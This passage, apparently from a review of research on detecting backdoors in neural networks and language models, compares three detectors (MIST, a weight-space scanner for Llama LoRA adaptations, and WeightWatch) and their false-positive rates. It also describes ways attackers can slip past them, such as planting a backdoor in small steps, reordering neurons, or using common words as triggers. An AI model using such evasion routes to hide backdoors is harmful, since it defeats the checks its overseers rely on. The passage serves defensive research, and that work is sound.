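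For each network in a pair, MIST takes the clean test pictures that the network assigns to a given class and records the outputs of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, before their activation function. It scales these values to between −1 and 1, sorts them into bins, and computes the share in each bin. The resulting histogram is the spectrum for that class. Individual neurons can behave quite differently from one training run to the next, but the overall distribution is more stable.

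The distance between two spectra is the square root of the summed squared differences between their bins. If three bins hold shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 before an update and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 after it, the distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14. A network with ten classes has ten of these distances. MIST combines them, without using any pictures with triggers, into a Mahalanobis distance from the 15 clean updates, and flags the new version if that distance exceeds the 99.9% chi-square cutoff.

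Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, house numbers, traffic signs and faces. They used eight kinds of backdoor, including visible patches, faint blends, reflections, wave patterns and the warping attack WaNet, and planted each one ten times per dataset through fine-tuning. Ten clean updates per dataset served as controls.

| Dataset | Attacks flagged after one update | Clean updates flagged |
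|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 72 of 80 | 0 of 10 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 80 of 80 | 0 of 10 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 57 of 80 | 0 of 10 |

MIST caught 286 of 320 attacks, or 89%. The wave pattern was the hardest to detect, with 30 of 40 caught. These results are good evidence that a threshold set on clean updates alone can catch many kinds of backdoor. On the same networks, three detectors that examine only one version had average accuracies of 64% to 75%, compared with 95% for MIST, though MIST also had an earlier version to work with. MIST flagged none of the 40 clean updates, but this control group is small enough that the true false positive rate could still be as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level.

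A second experiment shows what happens when the benign networks shift. Pasini and colleagues added one more clean fine-tuning step before the update under test and kept the old reference distribution. MIST now caught 297 of the 320 attacks, slightly more than before, but it also flagged 6 of the 40 clean updates. (The column headings in the published table do not match its contents. These counts come from the order of columns that fits nearly all of its accuracy figures.)

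The cutoff was set to flag one clean update in 1,000, but after one extra round of benign training it flagged about one in seven. The task, architecture and attacks were unchanged. Pasini and colleagues describe the decline as gradual and suggest recomputing the reference distribution when new clean data become available. They tested only one extra round, so MIST's performance over a long series of updates is unknown.

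When recomputing the reference, a defender must decide which version of the model to trust. If the defender always compares with the original, legitimate changes accumulate. Comparing with the latest version avoids this, but an attacker who can influence several updates could then introduce a backdoor in steps, each small enough to pass the detector.

Small benign updates might also cause false alarms, because the Mahalanobis distance grows when an update changes the spectra either less or more than the reference updates did. With ten classes and independent distances, the cutoff is 29.6, and MIST would flag even an unchanged network if the average clean distance were more than 1.7 standard deviations above zero. A defender could fix this by ignoring deviations towards smaller changes.

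MIST also assumes that the new data come from the same task as the old, so it doesn't cover a benign fine-tune for an unusual task. It requires the original training data and enough computing power to train 15 pairs of networks, so it suits an organisation updating its own model better than someone who downloads one.

### An honest adaptation that looked like a backdoor

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) compares two adaptations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion weights, with the original. One has a backdoor from poisoned training data, and the other is benign. Both used the same LoRA configuration, so the benign adaptation provides the control needed for the case of the unusual fine-tune.

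The detector measures how much each row of each weight table has changed. It converts each row's change to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average, and flags the model if any z-score is above 3. It also flags the model if the changes are concentrated in few directions.

| | Backdoored adaptation | Benign adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest z-score | 14.64 | 14.08 |
| Weight tables changed | 196 | 196 |
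| Share of all weights in those tables | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Verdict | Flagged | Flagged |

The benign adaptation was trained on only 1,299 examples, compared with 2,599 for the backdoored one, yet it was almost as anomalous. A model can therefore differ greatly from a trusted original without having been tampered with. One model of each kind is too few to establish how well the score separates the two groups in general, and Tanveer warns against treating the similar scores as statistically equivalent.

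The cutoff of 3 standard deviations would flag nearly any fine-tune, because about four rows in a 3,000-row table would exceed it by chance if the changes were Gaussian. A cutoff fitted to benign adaptations would be much higher, but one high enough to pass this benign adaptation would leave little margin for catching the backdoored one. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had more success with LoRA adapters, using several measurements and labelled examples of both benign and backdoored adapters.

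Tanveer also built a scanner that can work without the original model. It compares a model's responses to rare and special tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) with its responses to ordinary prompts, and checks the model's answers for suspicious actions. It then rates the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". In a test with 22 models, it rated four of the five backdoored models "backdoored", and rated the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious".

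Tanveer explains that rare and special tokens can produce unusual activity in a clean model too. The scanner compared inputs that are never ordinary against a baseline drawn from ordinary text. Anyone using it to approve models would have to review every clean one by hand. The strongest verdict raised no false alarms, but Tanveer had refined the rules on some of the same models, so the test is weak evidence of how the scanner would perform on new ones.

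### Calibrating on benign inputs

WeightWatch does not need a collection of benign models. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the difference between a fine-tuned language model and its original to choose what to monitor, then learn the normal range from ordinary conversations. The detector flags individual inputs and does not classify the model as a whole.

For two weight tables in each layer, they subtract the original weights from the new ones and split the difference into separate directions:

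ΔW = W_new − W_old = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each uᵢ is a direction in which the fine-tuning changed the layer's output, and σᵢ measures how strongly. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest directions per table, expecting the main behaviours added by fine-tuning to lie among them. While the model runs, the detector computes the cosine similarity between its internal activity a and each direction u,

cos(a, u) = (a · u) / (‖a‖ × ‖u‖),

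and records the lowest and highest values during ordinary use. An input that falls outside any of these ranges gets a flag.

Suppose a detector monitors t directions and sets each direction's range from n − 1 benign inputs. A new input from the same source has a 2/n chance of setting a new minimum or maximum in a given direction, so the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. The main tests used 1,160 directions and 45,000 calibration conversations, which gives a limit of about 5%. Measured rates were much lower, probably because many directions react to the same inputs.

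Zhong and Raghunathan report that WeightWatch flagged 56% to 100% of the responses to prompts with a trigger, across nine types of backdoored model, with average false positive rates below 1.04%. The 56% figure appears to come from an earlier batch of models that produced incoherent text. With retrained models, the lowest rate was 67% and the false positive rates averaged at most 0.7%.

The false positive rate also stayed low when the benign inputs changed. It averaged at most 0.39% on exam questions, which were not part of the calibration data, and never exceeded 1.3% on 1,000 prompts from another collection of conversations. These results test the effect of a shift in benign inputs, but not in benign models.

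Contamination remains a problem, and a range between the lowest and highest values is as fragile as a cutoff at the highest score. The model with the 67% rate had "2024" and "OpenAI" among its triggers, which are both common in everyday conversations, so the calibration data had already stretched the normal range to include some triggered inputs. When Zhong and Raghunathan repeated the experiment with made-up trigger words, the share of prompts flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27% to 53%. The share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%, so contamination did not explain all the missed prompts.

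WeightWatch can also contaminate its own range, because after each flag it widens the range to include the new value. A second prompt with the same trigger may therefore pass, which is why the published figures refer to catching a trigger "on first sight". If nobody uses the trigger while the detector is running, the backdoor goes undetected.

Zhong and Raghunathan repeated the analysis on five backdoored models without subtracting the original weights, to test how much the results depend on the original model. They allowed a false positive rate of about 10% for this version, compared with less than 1% for the standard method.

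| Model | Responses flagged, with subtraction | Without subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 45% |
| 4 | 100% | 43% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Without the original, the method still worked perfectly on two models and did no better than guessing on another. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the original model's random starting weights obscure the effects of fine-tuning. A defender with only the suspect model could not tell which case applied.

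An attacker could also spoil the subtraction by reordering the new model's neurons so that the two sets of weights no longer line up. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge this but note that the difference between the versions would then be suspiciously large.

Having the original model does not guarantee a useful score either. Zhong and Raghunathan tried a simpler detector that measures only how much the model's internal activity differs from the original's, with a cutoff meant to flag 2% of ordinary prompts. It flagged 39% to 85% of harmful requests that had no trigger, and for three of the five models it flagged these more often than the same requests with the trigger. The models had learned to refuse harmful requests during the same fine-tuning that planted the backdoor, so the size of the change could not distinguish the effects of safety training from those of the backdoor.
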